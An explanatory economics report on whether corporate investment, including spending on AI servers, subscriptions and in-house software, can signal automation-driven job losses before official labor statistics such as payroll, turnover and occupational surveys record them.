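# Can Corporate Investment Give Early Warning of Jobs Lost to AI?

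## What is to be predicted, and how late do the official figures show it?

Automation is the use of machines or software to do work that people did before. People were arguing about its effect on employment before computers existed. The Luddites smashed stocking frames in 1811, and John Maynard Keynes warned of technological unemployment in 1930. Artificial intelligence (AI) has revived the argument because it affects much office and professional work and because firms have adopted it quickly. *AI and the Two Margins of Work* (Esposito and Zhang, 2026) reports, based on Census Bureau figures, that 24 percent of US employers were using AI by October 2026.

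People who plan for job losses want to know about them in advance, but official labor statistics come out afterward and seldom record the cause. Corporate investment, meaning what firms spend on lasting assets such as buildings, servers and software, might give an earlier signal, because a firm generally has to pay for a technology before it can replace workers with it. How useful that signal could be depends on what exactly it should predict and how long the official figures take to show the losses.

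### Jobs lost to automation, gross and net

The event to forecast is a fall in labor demand caused by automation, in which firms need fewer hours of human work for the same output because technology now does some of the tasks. Headcounts also fall for other reasons. In a recession, firms need fewer hours because they sell less. When a company offshores its call center, the work takes about as many hours, but people in another country do it. A company that hired too many people in a boom may let its staff shrink back to the old ratio of workers to sales. Any of these can produce the same fall in the employment figures as automation. Telling them apart requires data on output and on who, or what, now does the tasks, and employment statistics cover neither.

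A hypothetical small software company has ten people on its support desk. Each answers 200 customer questions a week, 2,000 in all. The company buys an AI tool that settles half of them, so the remaining 1,000 need only five people. The loss of five jobs' worth of work is the displacement effect. Support now costs less per customer, so the company cuts its price and gains customers, and questions rise to 2,400 a week. People still answer half, which takes six of them, and the extra job is the scale effect. Somebody also has to check the tool's answers and write the help pages it draws on. This new work creates one more job, which is the reinstatement effect. The desk ends up with seven people.

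In symbols, let $\ell$ be the human labor per question, $Q$ the number of questions and $N$ the labor in new tasks, with 0 for before and 1 for after:

$$\Delta L = Q_0(\ell_1-\ell_0) + \ell_1(Q_1-Q_0) + N = -5 + 1 + 1 = -3$$

Employment holds up only if the scale and reinstatement terms together offset the displacement term. Esposito and Zhang use a fuller version that counts paid hours and adds the people firms hire to develop new products. The ideas of displacement and reinstatement come from the economists Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo, who formalized them in 2019. Reinstatement has been large in the past. Esposito and Zhang cite an estimate by David Autor and colleagues that about six in ten US workers in 2018 held jobs with titles that did not exist in 1940.

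The support desk has a gross loss of five jobs and a net loss of three. Statisticians, however, usually count by worksite, or establishment. They define gross job losses as the jobs that disappear at establishments that shrink or close, gross job gains as the jobs that appear at establishments that grow or open, and the net change as the difference. By that definition the desk's gross loss is only three, because cuts and additions within one worksite offset each other.

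A forecast of job losses can be right about gross losses and wrong about net losses. Esposito and Zhang followed 72 industries from the end of 2022 to early 2026. Establishments already open at the start shed jobs equal to 13.6 percent of 2019 employment, net of their own expansions, but new establishments more than made up for it. A forecast of heavy losses at existing workplaces would therefore have been right, even though total employment grew. Those losses are not much evidence about AI's effect, since they were no faster than between 2019 and 2022.

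A fall in the demand for labor also does not have to show up as lost jobs. The company could keep all ten people and cut them from 40 hours a week to 28, which removes the same amount of paid work. It could hold down their wages. Or it could lay off nobody, stop recruiting and wait for three people to leave. Stopping recruitment is the cheapest of these adjustments, with no severance to pay and nothing to announce, so an early effect is likely to appear there, where it is also hardest to detect.

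### What the official series count

The headline monthly jobs figure comes from a Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) payroll survey of about 119,000 businesses and government agencies, which together account for roughly 26 percent of nonfarm jobs. The survey counts jobs on the payroll in the pay period that includes the 12th of the month, and BLS publishes the result three to four weeks later, by industry but not by occupation. BLS's *The Employment Situation* (2026), the report for October, gives a margin of error of plus or minus 122,000 on the monthly change, at 90 percent confidence. The average monthly gain over the preceding year was 48,000. PBS News' *U.S. hiring stalls as employers cut 6,000 jobs in November* (2026) reported that BLS announced the November loss on 4 December, when economists had expected a gain of 90,000. With the October margin of error, the true change in November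 could plausibly be anywhere from a loss of 128,000 to a gain of 116,000.

BLS then revises each figure in the following two months, as late returns arrive. It first put job growth for September 2026 at 29,000, then raised it to 60,000, and by December had cut it to 3,000, according to Money Tracker Daily's *Jobs Report* (2026), which reposts the official numbers. Once a year BLS also resets the series to a near-complete count from the tax records that employers file for unemployment insurance. This benchmark revision has averaged 0.2 percent of employment over ten years, but the most recent final one lowered the level for March 2025 by 862,000 jobs, or 0.5 percent, as BLS's *CES Benchmark Announcement* (2026) reports. If the error built up evenly, the monthly reports had overstated job growth by about 70,000 a month for a year. BLS first estimated the error in September 2025, at 911,000,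 in its *Current Employment Statistics Preliminary Benchmark (National)* (2025). For March 2026, BLS's *Current Employment Statistics Preliminary Benchmark (National)* (2026) puts the preliminary revision at only 79,000 downward, and the final one will come in February 2027.

The household survey comes out on the same day. Census Bureau interviewers contact about 60,000 eligible households a month and ask what each person did in the week of the 12th. Unlike the payroll survey, it counts people rather than jobs, so someone with two jobs appears once, and it includes self-employed people whom the payroll survey leaves out. Interviewers also record occupations, which no other official monthly series does. Because the sample is small, total employment has to move by about 650,000 in a month for BLS to treat the change as statistically significant, and researchers following a single occupation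 have to pool many months. BLS does not revise the monthly figures as it does for payrolls, though it recalculates seasonal factors and updates its population totals once a year.

This series also has a gap, because the federal government shut down from 1 October to 12 November 2025 and nobody conducted the October interviews, then or later. BLS's *2025 federal government shutdown impact on the Current Population Survey* explains that there are no estimates for that October or for the fourth quarter of 2025, and that the 2025 average is based on eleven months. In November only 64.0 percent of households responded, a record low. *A Missing Piece*, from the data archive IPUMS, adds that the gap interrupts the linked interviews that make it possible to follow the same person from month to month, for instance from one occupation to another.

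BLS could still collect October's payroll records later, and it published the results with November's. It first estimated that payrolls fell by 105,000 jobs in October, revised the loss to 173,000 a month later in *The Employment Situation* for December, and now puts it at 140,000.

The job openings and turnover survey measures hiring itself, but it lags the payroll survey by roughly another month. It gives the number of openings on the last business day of the month and all hires, quits and layoffs during the month, by industry and size of establishment but not by occupation. BLS's *Job Openings and Labor Turnover* (2026), which came out on 1 December, counts 5.4 million hires and 5.2 million separations in October. The headline change in payrolls is the small difference between two flows of that size. BLS also revises these figures, and it raised its count of September hires by 67,000.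 The shutdown delayed this survey too, and BLS had to merge the September 2025 release with October's, according to PYMNTS's *BLS Cancels 2 Economic Data News Releases After Government Shutdown*.

The quarterly census of employment and wages, which BLS compiles directly from unemployment insurance records, is much more complete. It covers nearly every employer, by county and industry, but again not by occupation. BLS published the figures for the first quarter of 2026 on 28 August, five months after the quarter ended (BLS, *County Employment and Wages*, 2026). It updates a year's published quarters as later ones come in. The gross job gains and losses defined above come from the same records, and BLS scheduled those for the first quarter of 2026 for release on 28 October (BLS, *Business Employment Dynamics Summary*, 2026).

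Only the annual occupational survey covers occupations in detail. BLS's *Occupational Employment and Wages* (2026) covers about 830 of them, including customer service representatives, one of the ten largest occupations in the country, with average pay of $46,590. It was published on 15 May 2026 and describes May 2025, but some of its data are older. According to BLS's *Occupational Employment and Wages Technical Note*, the estimates pool six half-yearly panels reaching back to November 2022. BLS takes each establishment's size from recent tax records, but its information on the mix of occupations can be up to three years old. In *OEWS Wages*, California EDD advises against using the survey to follow changes over time.

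The Census Bureau's business dynamics statistics are the slowest. They count jobs created and destroyed each year by age of firm, but again not by occupation. Esposito and Zhang, writing in November 2026, still use the 2023 release.

New firms matter here because much new work starts in them, and official statistics record them late. Esposito and Zhang contrast an established software business, which already has customers, support tickets and a payroll, with an entrepreneur who has an idea for a product. If AI answers the established business's tickets, the lost hours can show up in the next pay period. The entrepreneur has to build the product, test it and find buyers before hiring anyone, often using unpaid time or freelancers who appear on no payroll. BLS adds new businesses to its payroll sample only twice a year, and fills the gap with a model that projects from the recent past. New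 occupations take even longer to get their own category.

Esposito and Zhang simulated how much this could distort the record. In one simulation, paid hours fell by 0.23 percent at the worst point and recovered in just under seven years. When they assumed that new work takes one to three years on average to reach the statistics, the measured fall was 0.6 to 1.0 percent and the recovery took up to 11.7 years. The delay is their assumption, and both work at micro1, a company that recruits people to help train AI models, so they have a stake in the subject of new work. But a delay in counting new work would exaggerate the loss whatever the exact numbers. A warning of lost jobs can therefore look right in payroll data for years even if new work has already made up the loss.

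### A support desk in January 2026

Suppose a large company employs 5,000 people in customer support, and about 100 of them leave each month. From 1 January 2026 it stops replacing them, because an AI tool answers the customer questions they would have handled. It lays nobody off, but it has about 300 fewer support staff by the end of March and about 1,200 fewer by the end of the year.

| Series | First figure covering January 2026 | Occupation visible? |
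|---|---|---|
| Payroll survey | about 11 February 2026 | no |
| Household survey | about 11 February 2026 | yes, in a small sample |
| Job openings and turnover | 13 March 2026 | no |
| Quarterly census | 28 August 2026 | no |
| Gross job gains and losses | 28 October 2026 (scheduled) | no |
| Occupational survey | spring 2027, if the usual delay holds | yes, diluted |
| Business dynamics statistics | late 2028 or after, at the present lag | no |

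The January payroll report was due on 6 February, and the accompanying benchmark announcement is dated 11 February. If the company is in the sample, the January payroll figure includes its reduction of perhaps 40 jobs. About 3,000 companies of the same size would have to do the same thing at the same time for the fall to match the survey's margin of error. The reduction is even less likely to show up in the household survey. Most of the workers who left took other jobs or retired. The people who lost out are applicants the company never hired, and no statistic connects them to it.

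Job openings and hires should both drop by about 100 a month. BLS's *Job Openings and Labor Turnover* (2026) for January, published on 13 March, put hires at 5.3 million, unchanged. The layoffs figure, which the press tends to watch, would never show this case. The quarterly census includes the company's own records, with 300 fewer jobs by March, but outsiders see only totals by county and industry. BLS classifies worksites by their main activity, so support staff who work in a bank's offices count as banking jobs.

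That leaves the occupational survey, whose estimates combine six panels. If the company is among those BLS contacted in May 2026, its answer enters the May 2026 estimates, but the other five panels date from before the change. Five of the six panels will not postdate the change until the May 2028 estimates, which should come out in spring 2029. If the company had instead answered in November 2025, BLS could keep applying the old mix of occupations to a newer, smaller headcount, and managers and engineers would appear to have lost jobs as well as support staff.

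The delay a signal has to beat therefore depends on the question. The first official number that includes the change takes about six weeks to appear, a near-complete count takes eight months, and a solid figure for support jobs takes more than three years. A signal's lead time is the interval between it and the first official figure that shows the change. A signal specific to support work could arrive months after the hiring stopped and still lead the occupational survey by a year. Private data would be harder to beat than the survey. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *AI Economic Indicators* (2026) tracks more than 730 occupations in ADP payroll records, and the June edition included data through April.

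## Why might investment change before employment does?

A firm that replaces workers with technology usually spends money before it cuts labor. It compares the cost of a person with the cost of a machine, buys and installs the machine, and reorganizes the work around it. Then it slows hiring, and finally it lets people leave or dismisses them. If these steps take long enough, a rise in labor-substituting investment, meaning spending on technology that does tasks workers did, could be visible before the jobs are lost.

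### From the purchase to the lost job

Take the hypothetical support desk again, where an answer takes a person 12 minutes. If an hour of their work costs the company $30, an answer costs $6. An AI answer costs whatever the computing costs, say 50 cents including retries, plus the time a person spends checking it and correcting mistakes. At two minutes a question, that adds a dollar. Esposito and Zhang build their model of automation on this comparison. Let $w$ be the hourly cost of labor, $h$ the hours a person needs for the task, $v$ the hours of human review and $c$ the cost of computing. The firm automates the task when

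$$c + wv \le wh$$

At the support desk, an answer costs $1.50 with the tool and $6 without it. Review would still cost $1 per answer however cheap computing became, and a tool whose answers each took 12 minutes to check would save nothing.

The savings per answer also have to cover the cost of getting started. Suppose a company spends $150,000 to connect the tool to its customer records, test it and train the staff. At 1,000 questions a week, the tool saves $234,000 a year and recovers the setup cost in about eight months. At 100 questions a week, that would take more than six years. Large firms therefore have more reason to adopt AI first. In *The Adoption of Industrial AI in America*, McElheran, Yang and colleagues (2026) used a mandatory Census Bureau survey of about 28,500 manufacturing establishments and found that size was a significant predictor of AI use. Only 22.8 percent of plants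 used any AI in 2021, and plants named cost as a leading barrier.

Suppose the company with 5,000 support staff signs its contract in April 2025, spends the rest of the year on installation and testing, and stops replacing leavers in January 2026. If the tool can eventually do the work of 2,000 people and 100 leave each month, the company can cut those 2,000 jobs in 20 months without layoffs, unless it needs to cut them sooner. In this example, the spending starts nine months before the first job goes unfilled and about two years before the occupational survey first reflects the change. An outsider gets this early warning only by seeing the spending and recognizing what it is for.

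Firms' slowness to cut labor probably explains little of investment's lead over employment. Hamermesh (1984), in *The Demand for Labor in the Long Run*, a survey of theory and estimates, judged that most lags in the adjustment of labor demand are not very long. If that holds for AI, most of the lead has to come from the months firms spend installing the technology and reorganizing around it.

### Why the spending comes in bursts

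The $150,000 is a fixed cost, which the company pays whether the tool handles 500 questions a week or 5,000. Upgrading a little every month would mean paying such costs each time. Firms keep an aging system until the gain from replacing it covers the full cost, then replace it all at once.

Many purchases are also hard to undo, which economists call irreversibility. A used machine sells for less than it cost, and a company can't resell the work of connecting its software to its records. Irreversibility gives a firm a reason to wait while it is unsure whether a technology will work.

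Census Bureau records of about 7,000 large US manufacturing plants from 1972 to 1988 show plants both waiting to invest and investing in bursts. Net investment was close to zero in about 8 percent of the yearly observations. It exceeded a fifth of the plant's capital stock in about 18 percent, and those bursts made up about half of all investment.

A burst of investment stands out against a firm's quiet years, so it is easy to date. Its effects are also likely to last. Baley and Blanco (2024) fitted a model with fixed costs and irreversibility to data on individual firms' investment and found that irreversibility doubles the persistence of fluctuations in capital. A company that cannot resell its customer-support system has little reason to go back to hiring people to answer the same questions if wages fall a little. National totals are less informative because one firm's burst coincides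 with another's quiet year. The total jumps only when many firms buy at the same time, and they may be replacing worn-out equipment.

### Why the effect comes later

Installing a new technology is often less work than adapting the firm to it. In *The Productivity J-Curve*, Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson (2018) studied general purpose technologies, which spread through the whole economy, keep improving and lead to further inventions. Electricity is one example, and they argue that AI may be another. Firms that adopt such a technology have to create new processes, train workers and give managers experience with it. Adapting to electricity took a generation because manufacturers had to reinvent the layout of the factory.

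Most of this effort never appears in the accounts as investment. Suppose 100 workers produce $10 million of output a year and the firm moves five of them to redesigning its processes. Output falls to $9.5 million with the same staff, so measured productivity drops by 5 percent, even though the five are building something valuable. When the new processes take effect, output rises without any recorded input to explain it, and the statistics overstate the improvement. This dip followed by a rise is called the J-curve. Brynjolfsson and colleagues inferred the size of the hidden investment from stock prices, reasoning that investors also pay for assets missing from the balance sheet. Their adjusted level of US productivity was 11.3 percent above the official one at the end of 2004 and 15.9 percent above at the end of 2017. The effect was large for software and smaller for hardware.

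The J-curve means that employment can hold steady or even increase just after investment rises, since the firm needs people to run the old system while others set up the new one. It also means that if two firms record the same spending but only one reorganizes, perhaps only that one will end up needing fewer people.

Evidence from inside firms supports a productivity dip but not a long wait for job losses. In *The Rise of Industrial AI in America* (2025), McElheran, Yang and colleagues combined Census surveys of manufacturers for 2017 and 2021 with performance data. Plants whose AI use was one standard deviation higher had total factor productivity (output relative to all inputs) 1.33 percent lower than otherwise similar plants. A second method, meant to isolate cause and effect, gave a loss of about 44 percent, but that estimate applies only to plants whose adoption depended on having AI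 expertise, and the researchers do not treat it as typical. At older plants, about half of the productivity loss was associated with abandoning management practices that had worked before.

During the dip, plants using AI also bought more industrial robots and shed workers. Over the four years to 2021, however, greater AI use was associated with employment growth of 0.8 percent, while employment in the sector fell by 1.5 percent. The researchers could not observe the year each plant adopted AI, so the study gives no figure for the time between investment and job loss. Its data also predate the chatbots released in late 2022.

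### Whether employment falls at all

A firm can complete all of these steps and still end up with more workers. The outcome depends partly on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how strongly firms shift between capital and labor when their relative price changes. If labor becomes 1 percent more expensive relative to capital and firms use 1.6 percent more capital per worker to produce the same output, the elasticity is 1.6. When the elasticity is above one, cheaper capital lowers labor's share of income.

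It also depends on customers. For a firm with two inputs, Hamermesh gives a rule that combines the two, and Angrist (2017), in *Notes on Labor Demand*, splits the same rule into a substitution effect and a scale effect:

$$\frac{\Delta L}{L} = s_K\,(\sigma-\eta)\,\frac{\Delta r}{r}$$

Here $L$ is labor, $s_K$ is capital's share of costs, $\sigma$ is the elasticity of substitution, $\eta$ is the elasticity of product demand (the percentage by which sales rise when the price falls 1 percent) and $r$ is the price of capital. If capital makes up 0.3 of costs and its price falls by 10 percent, the firm's costs fall by 3 percent, and so do its prices. With a demand elasticity of 1, sales rise by 3 percent, which would raise labor by 3 percent if nothing else changed. But the firm also substitutes capital for labor, which lowers labor by 3 percent (0.3 × 10) times the elasticity of substitution.

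| Elasticity of substitution | Elasticity of product demand | Labor lost to substitution | Labor gained from sales | Change in labor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 1 | −1.8% | +3.0% | +1.2% |
| 1.6 | 1 | −4.8% | +3.0% | −1.8% |
| 1.6 | 2 | −4.8% | +6.0% | +1.2% |

The same technology, with a substitution elasticity of 1.6, reduces employment in one market and raises it in another, so the type of capital alone does not determine the direction of the effect. Economists have estimated the elasticity of substitution separately for software and equipment, but even an exact figure would not be enough to predict the direction without knowing demand. In the last row, labor's share of income falls while employment rises, so a falling labor share does not prove that jobs were lost.

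A single firm can win customers from its rivals, so its demand elasticity is usually higher than its industry's. The firm might be in the last row of the table while its industry is in the middle one. Hamermesh leaves out the sales term for an economy at full employment, where total output cannot grow. Without that term, labor demand falls by 1.8 or 4.8 percent if wages don't change.

The rule assumes that competition forces firms to pass on the whole saving to customers. If the firm in the first row kept half of it as profit, sales would rise by only 1.5 percent, and labor would fall by 0.3 percent instead of rising by 1.2 percent. The rule also assumes that firms can buy as much labor and capital as they want at the going price, and that the available techniques stay the same. This last assumption fits a fall in the price of familiar machines better than the arrival of AI that can do new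 tasks. The rule also compares only long-run positions, so it can't predict when changes will happen.

### How fast the technology arrives

Esposito and Zhang model a 50 percent gain in the efficiency of the computing behind AI and a 25 percent cut in the effort needed to start a new product. In their model, when the efficiency gain arrives all at once, paid hours immediately fall by 4.6 percent, because firms need fewer hours for the same output and cannot find more customers right away. Hours return to their old level after about three years.

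When the same gain spreads over seven years, employment in the main case dips by only 0.23 percent, because sales and new products have time to grow as the old tasks disappear. That dip is about the size of the average annual benchmark revision to payrolls. When the gain spreads over two years, employment falls by 1.1 percent, which would show up as a stall in total employment. So how quickly firms invest may matter as much for a warning as how much they invest.

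These numbers depend heavily on the assumption that existing products take time to reach more customers. Without it, even the sudden gain lowers hours by only 0.07 percent. Esposito and Zhang chose the size of the gain and the speed of adjustment as scenarios and did not estimate them from actual AI adoption. They also assume that established firms have everything they need to run AI from the start and face no integration costs. The model therefore helps explain why speed matters, but it cannot show how long before job losses spending changes.

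*The Labor Market Incidence of New Technologies* (2025) finds that automation reduced demand for some occupations relative to others over four decades. The change was slow enough for shifts in employment to absorb about two-thirds of it, and wages absorbed the rest. The paper also considers a case in which AI reaches the same scale by 2030. Workers would then have far less time to change occupations, and wages might change well before employment did.

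To study the spread of computers, Esposito and Zhang followed 84 industries from 1978 to 1998. They ranked the industries by exposure, meaning how many automation patents related to the work their employees did, and separated firms that existed before 1977 (incumbents) from those that entered later. The table compares an industry whose exposure was one standard deviation above average with an industry of average exposure. The differences are in percentage points of the industry's 1978 employment, with standard errors in parentheses.

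| Year | Employment at incumbents | Employment at entrants |
|---|---|---|
| 1982 | −4.95 (1.84) | +0.82 (1.28) |
| 1998 | −9.39 (6.57) | +5.94 (7.17) |

The early loss at incumbents is more than twice its standard error, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. The later gain at entrants is smaller than its standard error, so the true figure could well be zero or negative. The data are consistent with incumbents contracting before entrants grew, but they are good evidence only of the contraction.

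Even that part has other possible causes. The United States was in a deep recession in 1982, and the patents date from the 1980s, so the measure of exposure overlaps in time with the outcome. When Esposito and Zhang ranked industries by how routine their office work was, the gaps were small and imprecise. They say their results do not establish a causal delay of three to five years. The comparison also uses patents, not spending, so it offers evidence on the order of job losses and gains but not on whether investment came before either.

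### When investment gives no lead

Investment is least likely to change before employment when firms rent the technology. A company that pays for an AI service by the month buys no lasting asset. Its payments are an operating expense, a cost charged to the current year, and they begin at about the time it starts using the tool. The capital expenditure (capex), meaning spending on assets that last more than a year, is made by the company that owns the servers, so outsiders can learn little from it about whose jobs are at risk. McElheran and colleagues found that AI use in manufacturing was associated with spending on cloud computing, which is rented, but not with computers the plant owned. Firms that rent still have to reorganize, and MIT Sloan quotes McElheran as saying that AI "isn't plug-and-play". Job losses may therefore still come after a delay, but there may be little investment to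 observe during it.

Employment can also change first. Managers who expect AI to take over a task next year may lay people off now, perhaps to help pay for the AI. A more cautious company may stop hiring while it tests a tool, because hiring, like investment, is expensive to reverse. In both cases employment would change before investment, and some of those companies might never buy anything.

In other cases investment follows sales. A retailer buys equipment and hires staff when its orders grow, and cuts both when they fall. Rising investment then reflects growing demand and points to more jobs. AI adoption did not follow this pattern in the 2021 manufacturing data, where plants that had grown faster since 2019 were no more likely to use AI intensively. But spending on ordinary machinery, which makes up much of total investment, may well follow the pattern.

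## Where does spending on automation appear in the accounts?

Suppose the company with 5,000 support staff spends $1 million on the AI tool that lets it stop hiring. It could buy servers and run an AI model on them, pay a provider for access to a model, or have its own programmers write the software. Each option could take over the same work at the support desk, but the spending would appear in different places in the company's accounts and in the national accounts that the Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA) compiles to calculate gross domestic product (GDP). An outsider looking for early signs of automation would find some of this spending much more easily than the rest.

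### Three ways to spend $1 million

If the company buys servers, it might spend $900,000 on the machines and $100,000 on wiring and cooling, all of which is capex. The company spreads the $1 million over the life of the equipment instead of subtracting it from profit at once. If the servers last five years, their $900,000 cost reduces profit by $180,000 a year.

BEA divides business investment into structures, equipment and intellectual property products, which include software. Under the rules in BEA's *Private Fixed Investment* (2019), equipment counts as investment if it lasts more than a year and firms would normally record it as an asset. Servers go under information processing equipment, while wiring and cooling go under structures because they are part of the building. If the servers are imported, BEA counts them as investment and then subtracts them as imports, so buying them adds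 nothing to GDP. Spending on imported servers is therefore easier to see in investment figures than in GDP growth.

A subscription is an operating expense, so a firm deducts all of it from that year's profit. BEA treats it as an intermediate input, something a firm uses up in making its own product. GDP leaves out such inputs because the price of the final product already includes their cost. *Concepts and Challenges of Measuring Production of Artificial Intelligence* (Highfill, Wasshausen and Prunchak, 2025) gives an example in which a software company pays $25 for three months' use of an AI code generator and sells the resulting program for $100. The $25 is an intermediate input, and only the $100 counts as investment. The length of the contract matters because BEA counts software as investment if it is used for at least a year.

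If a company's own programmers write the software, the company records part of their pay as an asset and the rest as an operating expense. BEA calls software written this way "own-account" and counts it as investment. Any AI research the programmers must do first counts as research and development, which is also investment. In another example from Highfill and colleagues, a telecommunications company builds a customer service application in-house, and the accounts show $50 of research and $50 of software.

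| What the user buys | In the user's accounts | In the national accounts | Who appears to invest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Servers, wiring and cooling | Capex | Equipment and structures, minus imports | The user |
| Subscription or rented computing | Operating expense | Intermediate input | The provider, when it buys servers |
| Its own programmers' time | Part capex, part operating expense | Own-account software, research and development | The user |

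None of these categories separates AI from other technology. *The AI Buildout and the Economy* (Soto, Thieu and Allen, 2026), a Federal Reserve note, approximates AI's contribution to GDP growth by adding up spending on software, data centers, power facilities and computers, then adjusting for imports. Another method extends the pre-2023 trend and treats spending above it as AI, but it becomes less reliable over time as other changes affect spending. BEA (2025) announced separate figures for data center investment that September, but the accounts still count a server that answers customer questions the same way as one that stores family photos.

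### Rented AI points to the seller

If a bank in Ohio rents its AI and stops replacing the clerks who leave, the servers appear only in the provider's capex, perhaps a year or two earlier. Some of those servers will be used by customers abroad, and others will train the provider's next model. Investment data can therefore miss the companies that buy automation even when it identifies the seller.

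Bontadini, Corrado and colleagues (2026) list this among three main sources of error in measuring how far AI has spread. Even the seller can be hard to identify. Hyperscalers, the few companies such as Amazon and Microsoft that rent out computing on the largest scale, increasingly lease data centers from other firms, so Soto and colleagues expect hyperscalers' own capex to understate the buildout more and more. BEA also publishes tables of what each industry buys, which could in principle be used to trace the spending back to the bank, but Highfill and colleagues point out that the tables have no product category for AI alone.

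Some firms start using AI without spending anything extra. As the think tank Brookings notes, software companies have added AI features to existing products without raising prices.

### How firms pay for AI, and the staffing they expect

Finding out how much AI a firm rents requires asking the firm. For *Artificial Intelligence, Productivity, and the Workforce*, Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues (2026) surveyed 734 senior financial executives, most of them chief financial officers (CFOs). Of these, 602 were members of a panel run by Duke University and the Federal Reserve Banks of Richmond and Atlanta, and answered between 11 November and 8 December 2025. The other 132 answered a supplementary survey by mid-January. The paper's *Internet Appendix* (2026) gives the response rate as 24 percent of the full panel, or 45 percent of the members who had answered any survey in the previous two years.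 The median firm had 118 employees. A little over a fifth had at least 500, which the researchers count as large.

About 59 percent of the firms invested in AI in 2025, and 85 percent expected to in 2026, counting subscriptions as investment. Most of the amounts were small. The median large firm planned to spend $300,000 in 2026 and the median small firm $12,500, or $258 per employee for large firms and $357 for small ones. Among firms that had not invested, 42 percent said the technology was too immature, which was the most common reason.

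In answer to a follow-up question, 183 of the CFOs said how they would divide their AI spending in 2026. The averages leave out a small "other" category.

| Type of spending | Large firms | Small firms |
|---|---|---|
| Subscriptions, services and training | 54% | 65% |
| Developing their own AI systems | 31% | 24% |
| Hardware | 13% | 7% |

A large firm that divided the median $300,000 this way would spend $39,000 on hardware, the part that most clearly counts as capex. About half of small firms and nearly two-thirds of large ones expected their AI spending to equal less than 1% of their capex. A firm's total capex would therefore show almost nothing about its use of AI.

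The survey also gives an estimate of capital deepening, the rise in capital per worker. Baslandze and colleagues split the growth in revenue per worker that CFOs attributed to AI into two parts:

$$\Delta\ln\frac{Y}{L} = \alpha\,\Delta\ln\frac{K}{L} + \Delta\ln A$$

Here $Y$ is revenue, $L$ is labor, $K$ is capital, $\alpha$ is capital's share of income (0.3 on average, but varied by sector), and $A$ is everything else. CFOs expected AI to raise revenue per worker by 1.8 percent in 2026, and capital deepening accounted for about 15 percent of that, or 0.27 percentage points. With $\alpha$ at 0.3, that implies only about 0.9 percent more capital per worker. In the computer boom of the 1990s, capital deepening contributed about as much to productivity growth as all other sources combined. But $A$ also includes the benefit of rented AI, because the user doesn't own the servers. The result therefore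 shows only that the typical user doesn't own the capital AI needs, which could still be large.

Large firms expected AI to reduce their employment by an average of 0.7 percent in 2026, while small firms expected an increase of 0.08 percent. For 2025, both groups put the effect at about zero. Half of all firms wrote that AI would not replace any roles, and 44 percent described at least some replacement. Weighted to represent the economy, the answers imply about 502,000 fewer jobs in 2026, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 262,000 to 741,000. High-skill services account for 271,000 of these and finance for 111,000. The estimates for manufacturing and construction and for low-skill services are too imprecise to distinguish from zero. CFOs expected the share of routine clerical workers to fall by more than two percentage points by 2028, mostly at large firms, and expected small firms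 to add technical staff.

These are rough forecasts. The CFOs chose from bands such as 1 to 5 percent, and the researchers converted each band to its midpoint. The same panel's past forecasts of sales and wages were close to the actual results, but judging how many jobs AI in particular will remove is harder. The survey also leaves out firms that do not exist yet. Even if the central estimate is right, it comes to about 42,000 jobs a month, roughly a third of the payroll survey's margin of error.

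Firms that spent more on AI were more likely to expect clerical workers to make up a smaller share of their workforce. Most of that spending is never recorded as capital expenditure, so subscription data might give a warning that investment data do not.

### Software written in-house

Software a company writes for itself isn't sold, so BEA has no market price for it and values it by adding up its production costs. It multiplies the number of programmers and similar workers in BLS's occupational survey by their wages, then counts only the share for time it assumes they spend on new software for their employer. That share used to be half for every occupation, but BEA (2023) gave each occupation its own share and added more occupations, such as web developers and database administrators. BEA adds the cost of benefits, other inputs and capital use to these wages.

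Suppose a company has ten programmers who each cost $200,000 a year and spend half their time on new in-house software. Leaving other costs aside, BEA would count $1 million of investment. The team finishes four projects a year. Then the company buys AI coding tools, each programmer finishes 50 percent more projects, and the company keeps only eight programmers. They finish 4.8 projects a year, 20 percent more than before, but measured investment falls 20 percent to $800,000.

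*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (2026) is a study of more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site for storing and sharing code. It found that AI tools, including autonomous agents, raised the number of code changes by 180 percent but the number of projects by only 50 percent.

The company's payments for the coding tools would not make up the difference, because BEA estimates most other inputs in proportion to pay. Until it updates the ratio, that part of the estimate also falls when the company cuts programmers, even if its AI bill is rising. Adjusting for inflation doesn't solve the problem either. Pay per project has fallen by a third, from $250,000 to about $167,000, but according to Fleming (2024), the price index for software relies largely on license prices and programmers' wages. To the extent that the index follows wages, it does not reflect this fall. BEA's *Preview of the 2026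 Annual Update of the National Economic Accounts* (2026) does not list a new method for own-account software.

The quarterly figures are a bigger problem for early warning. Between annual updates, BEA uses payroll employment in a few computer-related industries to estimate own-account software (*Updated Summary of NIPA Methodologies*, 2023). If software publishers cut staff, BEA's estimate of the software that banks write for themselves also falls. These quarterly estimates therefore cannot give advance notice of a change in payrolls.

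Measured investment of this kind rose from $75.3 billion in 2020 to $97.4 billion in 2024, when companies had only begun to use AI coding tools, according to FRED's *Private Fixed Investment in Intellectual Property Products* (2025). Microsoft's *The state of global AI diffusion in 2026* (2026) reports that the number of US software developers rose by 8.5 percent in 2025. Microsoft sells AI coding tools, so it has an interest in that finding. If the finding is right, BEA's method should show more investment for 2025 too, but it would still understate the growth in software if each developer also produced more.

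Own-account software, which companies write for their own use, is only about a seventh of all software investment. BEA estimates the rest from sellers' receipts, which do not depend on programmers' pay. But if AI lets a company spend $200,000 of its programmers' time writing a program it used to buy for $1 million, measured investment falls by $800,000 although the company has the same software.

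### Prices, taxes and accounting rules

Falling prices can also hide automation. Haskel (2026), who worked on the study by Bontadini and colleagues, estimates that AI service prices fell 30 percent after adjusting for quality. If prices fell that much in a year, a company that kept spending $1 million would get 43 percent more AI. BEA tries to correct for this in its real, or inflation-adjusted, figures, but the result depends on the price index. Until 2023, BEA adjusted cloud computing with an index that had mostly risen since 2016, although research that allowed for quality showed falling prices. It now gives equal weight to BLS price data and a quality-adjusted index. If the BLS prices rose 2 percent and the quality-adjusted index fell 30 percent, the combined index would fall about 14 percent, and the same $1 million would appear to buy only 16 percent more.

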